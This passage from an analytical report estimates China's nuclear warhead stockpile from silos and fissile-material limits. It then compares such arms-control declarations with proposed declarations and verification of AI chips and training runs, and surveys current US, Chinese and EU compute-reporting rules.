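| Intercontinental missiles outside the new fields | 155 | 246 | 259 |
| The three new silo fields | 320 | 30 | 150 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 | 72 |
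| Bombers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Built for missiles not yet in service | – | 132 | 19 |
| Total | | 600 | 620 |

The number of warheads assigned to the new silos rose fivefold in a year, but the total rose by only 20, because most of the extra silo warheads had previously been listed as "not yet in service". The two categories together held 162 warheads in 2025 and 169 in 2026. Kristensen and colleagues say they cannot reproduce the Defense Department's total of more than 600 from the visible force unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. About a quarter of their estimate therefore depends on the department's total, so the agreement between the two figures is not independent confirmation. SIPRI's identical figure of 620 is not independent confirmation either, because Kristensen and Korda wrote that estimate too.

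Different assumptions could fill the same gap. In their 2025 edition, Kristensen and colleagues noted that assigning a warhead to every DF-26 launcher would also bring the total to just over 600. They thought this excessive for a missile with mostly conventional missions. If every launcher did have a warhead, the total would hardly change, but many more of China's warheads would be on missiles that can reach Guam but not the US mainland.

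### The silo fields as a worked example

The three silo fields that analysts found in 2021 are the largest source of uncertainty. For them, the sum becomes:

warheads = 320 silos × share filled × warheads per missile

| Silos filled | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 160 | 160 | 480 |
| All 320 | 320 | 960 |

The same 320 silos could therefore account for from 0 to 960 warheads. This range assumes that every silo works, that no missile carries more than three warheads, and that China has built warheads for the missiles it has loaded and no spares. The warheads need not be on the missiles, because the stockpile includes those in storage.

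The Defense Department reports that more than 100 silos hold DF-31-family missiles, though commercial images have not confirmed this. With one warhead per missile, that means at least 100 warheads. The department also counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which suggests an upper limit. If the 550 include all 320 new silos, China has 230 other launchers. If each of those has one missile, 170 are left for the silos. On these assumptions the silos account for 100 to 170 warheads, a range that includes the 150 Kristensen and colleagues chose.

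The number of warheads per missile could still change this result. In March 2023 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that one missile in the family, the DF-31A, could carry several warheads. In 2020 US Air Force intelligence had listed it as carrying one. Kristensen and colleagues still assume one, because carrying several would require a smaller warhead and shorten the missile's range. If each missile carries three instead, 170 filled silos would hold 510 warheads.

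### A ceiling from plutonium and uranium

A modern nuclear warhead usually has two stages. The first contains plutonium, and its explosion sets off a second stage that contains highly enriched uranium. A state that runs short of either material cannot build more warheads of this kind, so the ceiling is the smaller of two numbers:

- plutonium stock ÷ plutonium per warhead
- enriched uranium stock ÷ enriched uranium per warhead

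China has not published its military stocks of enriched uranium or plutonium. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, estimated them from Chinese accounts of the plants that made them. The Lanzhou enrichment plant began producing weapon-grade uranium in January 1964. Zhang estimated the plant's capacity for each year from then until around 1980, when it apparently switched to civilian fuel, and calculated that it could have made about 6.4 tonnes. He made similar estimates for a second enrichment plant and for two plutonium reactors that closed in the mid-1980s. He then subtracted what China had used in nuclear tests and reactor fuel or lost in processing, which left about 14 tonnes of enriched uranium, give or take 3, and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 0.6.

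The amount in each warhead is also secret. Figures in Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, imply 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of enriched uranium. A cautious ceiling uses the largest plausible stocks and the smallest amounts per warhead:

- 3,500 kg of plutonium ÷ 3 kg = about 1,170 warheads
- 17,000 kg of uranium ÷ 15 kg = about 1,130 warheads

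Uranium is the limiting material here, with enough for about 1,130 warheads. With the lowest estimates of stocks and the highest estimates of material per warhead, the limit would be only 440. If China has 620 warheads, at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

Other estimates of the ceiling are similar. Researchers at Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2026) traced China's warhead production from official documents and satellite images. They concluded that 2.9 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 600 to 1,100 warheads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Expected to Gain Capability to Deploy 2,000 Nuclear Warheads by 2035*. In *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, Swegle and Yeaw (2021) estimated 860 to 1,300.

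The method works best for rejecting extreme claims. In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, many of them hidden in tunnels. Kristensen pointed out that 3,000 warheads would need at least 9 tonnes of plutonium, but China was thought to have produced about 2. The study had also counted short-range missiles that he did not consider nuclear.

But a ceiling is a poor estimate of the actual number of warheads, because states keep some material in reserve. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the United States has 38.4 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them. At 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for 9,600 to 12,800 warheads, roughly three times the real stockpile.

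Ceilings estimated for China's arsenal have also turned out too low. In 2011 Kristensen used an estimate of 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 450 to 600 warheads, and thought China made enough tritium to maintain only about 300. In July 2020 James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment put his best estimate of the number China could produce at about 450, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. Every current estimate of the arsenal is higher than that. China did not necessarily produce new plutonium for the increase, since Zhang's higher estimate of past production is enough to explain it. The ceiling depends on how much plutonium China made in plants that closed about 40 years ago, and China has never officially declared that it stopped producing material for weapons, according to IPFM's *Countries*.

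New plutonium production could raise the ceiling further. China is building two large breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium as they run, and the first may already be operating. By some estimates, the pair could make more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 to 110 warheads. China says the reactors are civilian, and IPFM points out that their Russian fuel and technology rule out military use of the plutonium. But China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016, when it declared 40.9 kilograms, so outsiders would struggle to tell if some went to the military. NPEC, an American nonproliferation group that commissioned projections from Zhang, warned that by 2030 China could have enough additional material for thousands of bombs if civilian stocks and capacity are included.

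### Accuracy where the answer came out

Only the American releases have allowed a direct check of these methods. The first current total the United States released was 5,113 warheads for 2009, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimate was off by 13. When the 2020 figure came out, FAS reported that its estimate had been 50 too high. Its estimate for 2023 was 40 too low. All three errors are below 1.5 percent.

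The two later results show less skill than they seem to, because the stockpile was barely changing and a recent official figure was nearly enough by itself. Repeating the last published total would have given an error of 72 warheads for 2020 and only two for 2023. The 13-warhead error is better evidence of skill because FAS had no recent official total to start from, though it did have decades of American budgets, declassified documents and treaty data.

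FAS did much worse on retired American warheads. In 2021 it estimated 1,750, when the official figure was about 2,000, because it had assumed that workers were still dismantling around 300 a year. An estimate can quickly become inaccurate when outsiders don't know how fast the number is changing.

China's stockpile is more like the retired warheads than the American stockpile, because it is changing quickly, outsiders don't know the rate, and they have no declared past total to check their estimates against. China provides no treaty data or detailed nuclear budgets, so analysts rely on satellite images, parades, translated military texts, the standard layout of Chinese bases and statements by foreign governments. These sources are much better for finding launchers than for counting warheads.

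Even a disagreement between two estimates can be hard to interpret. In 2020 the Defense Department published its first figure for the Chinese stockpile, "low 200s", while FAS had estimated 290 for the same date. FAS's *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* suggested that the department might have counted only "operational" warheads, leaving out those for new missiles, unfinished submarines and bombers without an active nuclear role. Counted that way, FAS's own estimate would have been about 215. The two estimates therefore either nearly matched or differed by about 80 warheads, depending on what the department had counted, and only China could have said which figure was closer to the truth.

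### American forecasts since 2020

Forecasts add assumptions about China's plans to the uncertainty about its present force. The table lists those in the Defense Department's annual reports.

| Report | Stockpile at the time | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade | Doubled by the 2022 report |
| 2021 | – | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 | Undecided |
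| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Not repeated since |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 | Undecided |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 | Undecided |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 | Undecided |

In 2020 the Pentagon forecast that China's stockpile would "at least double in size" over the next decade (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). That wording strictly covers what happened, but the forecast was badly wrong about the pace, because the stockpile doubled in about two years. By November 2021 the Pentagon had replaced the forecast with a much higher one (Axios, *Pentagon sharply raises estimate of China's nuclear expansion*, 2021).

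The later forecasts seem to be simple extrapolations. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the department appears to have taken the number of warheads China added each year from 2019 to 2023 and assumed the same growth until 2030. Continuing that growth to 2035 gives the 1,500 warheads in the 2022 report. The 2035 forecast therefore added little information about China's plans beyond what was in the 2030 forecast.

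The department reported in December 2025 that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, "reflecting a slower rate of production", but it kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 75 a year. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added about 20 in 2025, a rate that would bring the stockpile to about 720 by the end of 2030.

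If China filled all 320 silos with single-warhead missiles and changed nothing else, it would have about 770 warheads. The other 230 needed to reach 1,000 would have to come from missiles with several warheads, new submarines or other systems. This is possible, since one version of the DF-5, which is also getting new silos, can carry up to five warheads. Korda wrote in January 2026 that the forecast was becoming more plausible. The slower growth suggests a lower number, but China may have been waiting for missiles to be ready before building more warheads.

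Existing material might just be enough for 1,000 warheads but would not be enough for 1,500, so China would have to produce more to reach the 2035 forecast. The Sasakawa researchers think China could have as many as 2,000 warheads by then.

### Whether Washington underestimates China

In March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the Defense Department has repeatedly underestimated China and that the department's finding of slower production makes no sense during a "massive nuclear expansion". Schneider is a former department official now at the National Institute for Public Policy.

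He has some evidence. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that China was rapidly overhauling the factories that make warhead components. The number of loaded silos also seemed to have risen from the 30 that FAS assumed in early 2025 to more than 100, which he takes to mean at least 70 more warheads.

But new factories show what China may be able to produce later, not what it produced in 2024. The figure of 30 was also assumed, not observed, and the same FAS estimate already included 132 warheads built for missiles not yet in service, so China could have loaded 70 more silos without building any new warheads. Schneider suggests that Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis explains the department's finding, but he offers no direct evidence of either.

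The higher forecasts he cites exceed the limit set by China's plutonium supply. One, by the analyst Richard Fisher, gives China between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads in 2035. At 3 kilograms each, they would need 19 to 25 tonnes of plutonium. China has about 3 tonnes, and the two breeder reactors might add another 3 by then. Those 6 tonnes would normally supply about 2,000 warheads. Designs that rely more on uranium could perhaps double that number, but Fisher's lower figure is more than three times 2,000.

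Schneider also quotes Christopher Yeaw, the senior American arms control official, who said in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. Yeaw's 2021 study found enough Chinese plutonium for at most 1,300 warheads, about a third of the American stockpile. Parity in total warheads would therefore require a great deal of new material, though he may have meant parity by another measure.

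Cotton's statement is fair for the forecast made in 2020 but not for older ones. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would have 818 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, which was over twice the Defense Department's own figure for that year. The 1984 and 2020 forecasts both missed a change of policy. China was shutting down its plutonium reactors when the first was made, and it had started work on its first silo field six months before the second came out. Since forecasts have been wrong in both directions, past underestimates are a weak reason to add warheads to today's estimate.

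### What a Chinese declaration would add

In a report for the April 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated that China practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security", but it gave no total for the country's warheads. An accurate total would replace outside estimates that range from about 450 to 1,100. A total near 450 would suggest that China had built few warheads for the new silos and that the Defense Department had overcounted, while one near 900 would suggest that many missiles carry several warheads, or that China has others that analysts have missed.

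A single declared total would help little in predicting the size of China's arsenal in 2030, which depends on how many silos China fills, what it puts on each missile and whether it makes more plutonium. Yearly totals would be more useful because they would show whether production really slowed in 2024. They would also give analysts a base for later estimates, as the American releases do.

Outsiders could not confirm a warhead total declared by China. They could reject a total of 3,000 because China lacks the fissile material for that many, and they would doubt a total of 200 because the visible force is too large. But if China declared 620 and had 800, the false figure would match the best foreign estimates and nobody outside could disprove it. To check the total, inspectors would have to count warheads in storage, which New START never required the United States or Russia to allow.

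## How a declaration of AI chips or training runs would work

A government could declare its AI compute by listing the chips in its territory, with their type, number, owner and site, or by giving notice of each training run above a set size. Inspectors could check a list of chips with existing methods, much as they checked missiles under New START. Checking what the chips have computed is harder, and most of the tools for it still need years of work.

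In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with detailed rules for declaring both AI chips and training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban large training runs, and they accept that the political will for it does not exist. But a treaty with looser limits could use the same reporting rules.

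### An inventory of chips

The draft treaty measures computing capacity against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Each country would report every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a group that large, but some start-ups and university laboratories would.

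Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would send a new international body a list of its AI chips, with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and the connections between them. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days, about twice as often as under New START, and would report any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the list until the body certified their destruction, so any fall in the total would have a documented cause. The body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments.

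Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry in which owners record which chips they have and where they keep them, with a new entry after every sale. They think governments could set one up in less than a year.

A chip count alone would reveal little about computing power, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies convert their chip counts into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios.

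### Notices of training runs

The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of it:

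100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer knows all four numbers. An outsider could estimate the number of chips from the size of the building and look up their peak speed, but would have to guess what fraction of that speed the chips achieved and how long the run lasted. At 30 percent of peak speed, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50 percent it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. Not knowing the length of the run would widen the range much further.

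A treaty also has to specify how to count operations. Chips like the H100 perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so they could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days at the lower precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Their definition of a training run also covers fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further.

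They would require a notice for any run above 10²² operations and ban runs above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²², but the 100,000 chips in the example would pass it in about four minutes and reach 10²⁴ in about seven hours. The low notice threshold makes sense if large runs are illegal. Without a ban, big developers would have to file notices for routine experiments, so a treaty meant only for disclosure would need a much higher threshold. If it were 10²⁶, the example run would reach it after 29 days.

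The notice in the draft treaty is closer to an application for permission. Before a training run began, the country would have to provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. The international body's staff could examine the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

Scher and colleagues also outline a less demanding agreement as a step towards the treaty. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed size. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of the data centres. The reports would leave out algorithms and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This agreement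 is much closer to what New START required, and a government could accept it without agreeing to any limits.

### Accounting for the chips' time

The list of chips also sets a limit on how much training a country can have done. In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the operator can show what the chips did for nearly all of that time, too few hours remain for a large undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

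In the accounts Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, user and time, then add up the chip-hours by purpose. It would publish each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor had checked the figures. In their invented example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making its AI more capable and 19 percent on serving customers, while 7 percent sits idle.

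They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company mostly does research or mostly serves customers, but not to enforce a low limit on training. In the example, 6 percent of the chip-hours is enough for 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 19 times the limit in the draft treaty. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the hours.

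Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors have to confirm both that the compute they are shown is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Arms controllers have long had to check the same two things, which they call the correctness and completeness of a declaration.

### Checking the entries by sampling

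*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A list of chips can be simple to verify. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the declared data centres and use the chips' unique identifiers to look for a random sample of those listed. Security cameras could then show whether the chips stay there.

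Inspectors who check a small random sample of entries are likely to find a false one, even if only a few percent are false. If 2 percent are false, each check has a 98 percent chance of landing on a true entry. The chance that 150 checks all do so is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

| Share of entries that are false | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one | False entries in a list of one million chips |
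|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 100,000 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 20,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If inspectors checked 150 entries and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that at least 98 percent of the list was accurate, whether it covered 10,000 chips or a million. But 2 percent of a million is 20,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To be confident that a smaller share of the list was false, the inspectors would need a larger sample. If they found a single false entry, they would have to find out why it was wrong, because it could be a clerical mistake.

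The calculation works only if inspectors draw the sample from the whole list and can go wherever the sampled chips are. Inspectors could check hundreds of serial numbers a day in a data centre, whereas New START inspectors could count the warheads on only one missile per visit.

Finding the right chip in the right place doesn't show what it has been computing. To check a declared training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator give a separate data centre enough information to repeat part of the run and compare the results. Both governments would have to trust that the code wouldn't leak from that data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

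Other checks would need less access. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that a chip's electric current can show whether it is doing its declared work, if the baseline recording is sound. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in checking only that chips run existing, permitted models. Lui considers this arguably easier than checking that training stays below a limit, but this approach would require all training to stop.

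In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and military and intelligence use of AI. Their forecast still depends on governments paying for new verification hardware and installing it in their data centres.

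*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also finds that the methods vary in maturity. It examines how to turn broad goals into claims that another country can check. For example, "we are developing AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but "no training run at these sites exceeded 10²⁶ operations this year" is specific enough to test.

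### Looking for sites that are not on the list

Inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so no sample, however large, can reveal undeclared sites. To test whether the list is complete, they need evidence from sources other than the declaring country.

Chip sales records are the most direct way to check a declaration. If manufacturers' records showed that a country had received 1.1 million chips but it declared only one million, it would have to account for the other 100,000. This check is practical because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and according to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them.

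The records are weaker for China, which also makes its own AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country. A Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips and still be consistent with the sales records. Monitoring factories would work better for new chips than for those already sold.

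A site's electricity use limits how many chips it can run, much as a country's plutonium limits how many warheads it can build. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, so 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts. If a country declared 20,000 H100s at a site that used 120 megawatts, others would have good reason to ask what the rest of the power was for. It might be for computers that do no AI work, which used most data-centre electricity in 2024. The number of operations chips perform per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so calculating the limit requires knowing which generation of chip is inside.

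Satellite images can reveal a large data centre through its size, electrical substation and waste heat. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each kind of evidence would be to foreign governments:

| Capacity of the site (in H100s) | Sales records | Satellite images | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
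| 1,000 | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Little use |
| 100 | Very useful | Little use | Little use |

The rating for sales records looks generous, given the uncertainty about smuggling. Scher and Thiergart are also more cautious about satellites, which they think are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. They would rather track chips from the plants that make them, of which there are fewer than 20.

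If the evidence pointed to an undeclared site, inspectors would have to visit it. The draft treaty allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. New START gave neither side a veto over routine inspections, although Russia achieved much the same effect in 2022 by exempting all its sites.

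### How chips differ from warheads

Chips are easier to count than warheads, but a count of them is harder to interpret. A warhead has only a military purpose, while the same AI chip can run a model for customers and train a new one on the same day. A national total therefore shows how much computing power a country has, but not how the country is using it.

Companies own most AI chips, so the US government would need legal powers to make those companies report. Scher and colleagues point to the treaty banning chemical weapons as a precedent. The United States implemented it through a 1998 law and Commerce Department rules that bound private firms. This suggests that private ownership is mainly an administrative obstacle.

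Chip totals would also go out of date much faster than warhead totals. The American stockpile never changed by more than 1.5 percent in a year between 2017 and 2023. AI chips typically last only a few years, and if they last four, owners replace about 6 percent of them every 90 days, even without any growth. The latest official American warhead figure dates from September 2023. A chip total that old would mostly describe hardware that owners had already replaced or were about to replace. A single publication would therefore be much less useful for chips than for warheads, and regular updates would be much more useful.

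Harack and colleagues write that states can observe the broad outlines of each other's investment in compute and power, but have no reliable way to learn what the computers are doing. Chinese silos pose the same problem, because other states can see them but can't reliably tell what is inside. A missile may stay in its silo for years, however, so inspectors have time to visit. An operator can change the work on a chip within minutes, and a visit would show only what the chips were doing that day, so inspectors would need continuous records of the chips' use.

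A chip total doesn't reveal how to train a model, just as a warhead total doesn't reveal how to build a warhead. A full training notice could reveal a great deal, because it includes code and data that companies protect from their competitors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures a government might guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the commercial and geopolitical concerns about publishing technical measures such as training compute are manageable, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry-wide figures. This is a good argument for publishing totals, but a much weaker one for publishing code and data, because competitors would want the details.

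A list of sites also has military value. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in fewer places, partly because these would be easier to watch and, if a country broke the treaty, to disable. A government worried about attack would see this as a reason to refuse to declare its sites, just as China has reason to withhold a list of its loaded silos. This matters less for the largest data centres, which rivals can probably find anyway.

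### Declarations that reveal less

Governments can protect some of this information by limiting who sees a declaration or how much detail it contains, but either limit reduces the assurance the declaration provides.

If the two governments exchanged declarations confidentially, largely as the United States and Russia did under New START, each would still receive the full list. But other countries and independent analysts could not compare the declarations with their own evidence, and the public would have to trust both governments' statements about compliance.

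A declaration can also give ranges, such as "10,000 to 50,000 chips" for a site or 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations for a training run. The example run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would fall in that range, but so would one three times as large. If a country declared a total of one to two million chips, others could not tell whether it had added several hundred thousand since its last report. Ranges would be enough to show who has the most compute, but too vague to enforce a limit that fell inside one of them.

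Declaring only percentages of compute would hide the scale. A company that reports spending 20 percent of its compute on research could be using 20,000 chips for it or 200,000. The percentage would help show whether the company was slowing its research relative to its other work, but not how large its training runs could be.

Cryptography allows a government to commit to a declaration now and reveal it later. The government runs its list through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes only the code. Others can't work out the list from the code, and adding random digits to each entry helps prevent them from guessing it. Changing even one entry would produce a different code. When the government later releases the list, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the published code.

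With a suitable function, the government can reveal one entry and prove that it was in the sealed list without opening the rest. Inspectors could choose 150 entries at random from a million, see only those, and visit the sites. They would have the same 95 percent chance of finding a false entry if 2 percent of the list were false, while the other 999,850 entries stayed secret. The government would have to seal the list before the inspectors chose, as with the warhead statements under New START.

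For training runs, the trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose could repeat the work and report only whether it matched the declaration, without passing on any code. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The article is some evidence of Chinese interest in such methods, but it does not commit the government to anything.

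A seal proves that the list has not changed since the government made it, but not that the list was true or complete, so inspectors would still need to visit sites. While the total stays sealed, nobody can compare it with sales records or electricity use, which are the main evidence of sites left off the list. A government could allow most of these comparisons by publishing its national total and sealing only the list of sites and owners.

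## What the United States and China disclose about AI compute now

China publishes a national total for its AI computing power and the United States does not, the reverse of their practice with warheads. American companies disclose a good deal about their chips in financial filings, and some Chinese laboratories have published unusually precise figures for individual training runs. The two governments began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, but they have announced nothing that would require either to tell the other about chips or training runs.

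### Government totals

The US government publishes no count of the AI chips in the country and no figure for their combined speed. The nearest official substitute is an estimate of electricity use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the Energy Department, estimated in December 2024 that American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. That figure includes data centres that do no AI work.

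China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces national computing totals in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations a second). The broadest total adds together ordinary servers, supercomputers and what officials call "intelligent computing", meaning AI chips.

| Date | Official Chinese figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280 exaFLOPS, including 90 for AI | All computing, at 32-bit precision |
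| June 2025 | 788 exaFLOPS | AI computing only, apparently at 16-bit precision |
| End of 2025 | About 1,590 exaFLOPS | AI computing only, apparently at 16-bit precision |

The AI figure rose almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, which overstates the real growth. Officials most likely switched from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster. The ratio between the two speeds varies widely from chip to chip, so outsiders can't convert the old series into the new one.

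At 16-bit precision, 1,590 exaFLOPS is the capacity of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. China added about 800,000 H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025. That looks fast for a country that could not legally buy the best American chips, and officials may have begun counting more sites. Nobody outside the government can tell whether they did, because the published total doesn't list sites or owners, or separate Chinese chips from foreign ones.

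A 2023 government plan set a target of more than 300 exaFLOPS of total computing by 2025, and the ministry has a reason to publish because its announcements show progress towards that target. Officials who want to show progress are more likely to overstate the total than understate it.

### Legal duties to report

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting requirement much like the ones in the treaty proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of each large computing cluster.

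A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a fast network and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100s could do that at 16-bit precision, or about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order didn't specify a precision.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customers' identities. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024. In September it proposed another, which would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. It had not finalized either rule when Biden left office. Some companies reported to the department under the order itself, but in confidence, so the public learned no totals.

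President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A second order directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). Congress had never written the duty into law, so revoking the order was enough to end it.

Under Trump's order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily let federal agencies test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing, explains that a classified test of hacking ability, rather than the size of the training run, determines which models qualify. The order explicitly rules out licensing, and an earlier outline would have given officials 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).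 Officials may therefore learn what a model can do without learning how many chips its developer owns.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

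These laws use compute to decide which companies must report, but don't require them to disclose how much they used. In California, a developer is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Such a company must publish a safety framework and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the official digest on CalMatters. Publishing the framework effectively confirms that the company has passed 10²⁶ operations, but the public can't tell whether it passed by a little or by a factor of 50.

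These laws hardly apply to clusters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state laws with international rules, notes that California and New York put duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill would also have covered the companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A company that owns 200,000 chips and rents them all out therefore has nothing to report under either law.

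CSIS found that legislators in both states removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passage. Illinois kept the requirement. All three laws could be short-lived, because a Senate draft would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The European Union requires much more from the same companies. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ operations, or once it becomes clear that it will. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Developers must also keep technical documents stating the operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

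European officials can therefore obtain figures for an American training run that no American official can demand. They must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public doesn't see the figures. The duties also apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, although openly released models below 10²⁵ operations are exempt from most of the paperwork.

China's rules focus on the content that AI models produce for the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before offering many kinds of chatbot to Chinese users. Regulators can ask about the size and sources of the training data. The rules set no compute threshold and don't require a company to declare its chips.

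The Chinese government probably knows a good deal about the country's AI compute anyway. Large data centres need a government review of their energy use before construction, and the ministry must collect figures from somewhere to produce its national totals. But this information stays within the government.

### Company disclosures

American AI laboratories used to routinely publish the size of their training runs. OpenAI stopped in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Most other developers of closed models have since done much the same.

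Meta was the main exception. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 reported that training the largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Documents released with the model put the total at about 31 million chip-hours. Meta was giving the model away, so it had less to protect.

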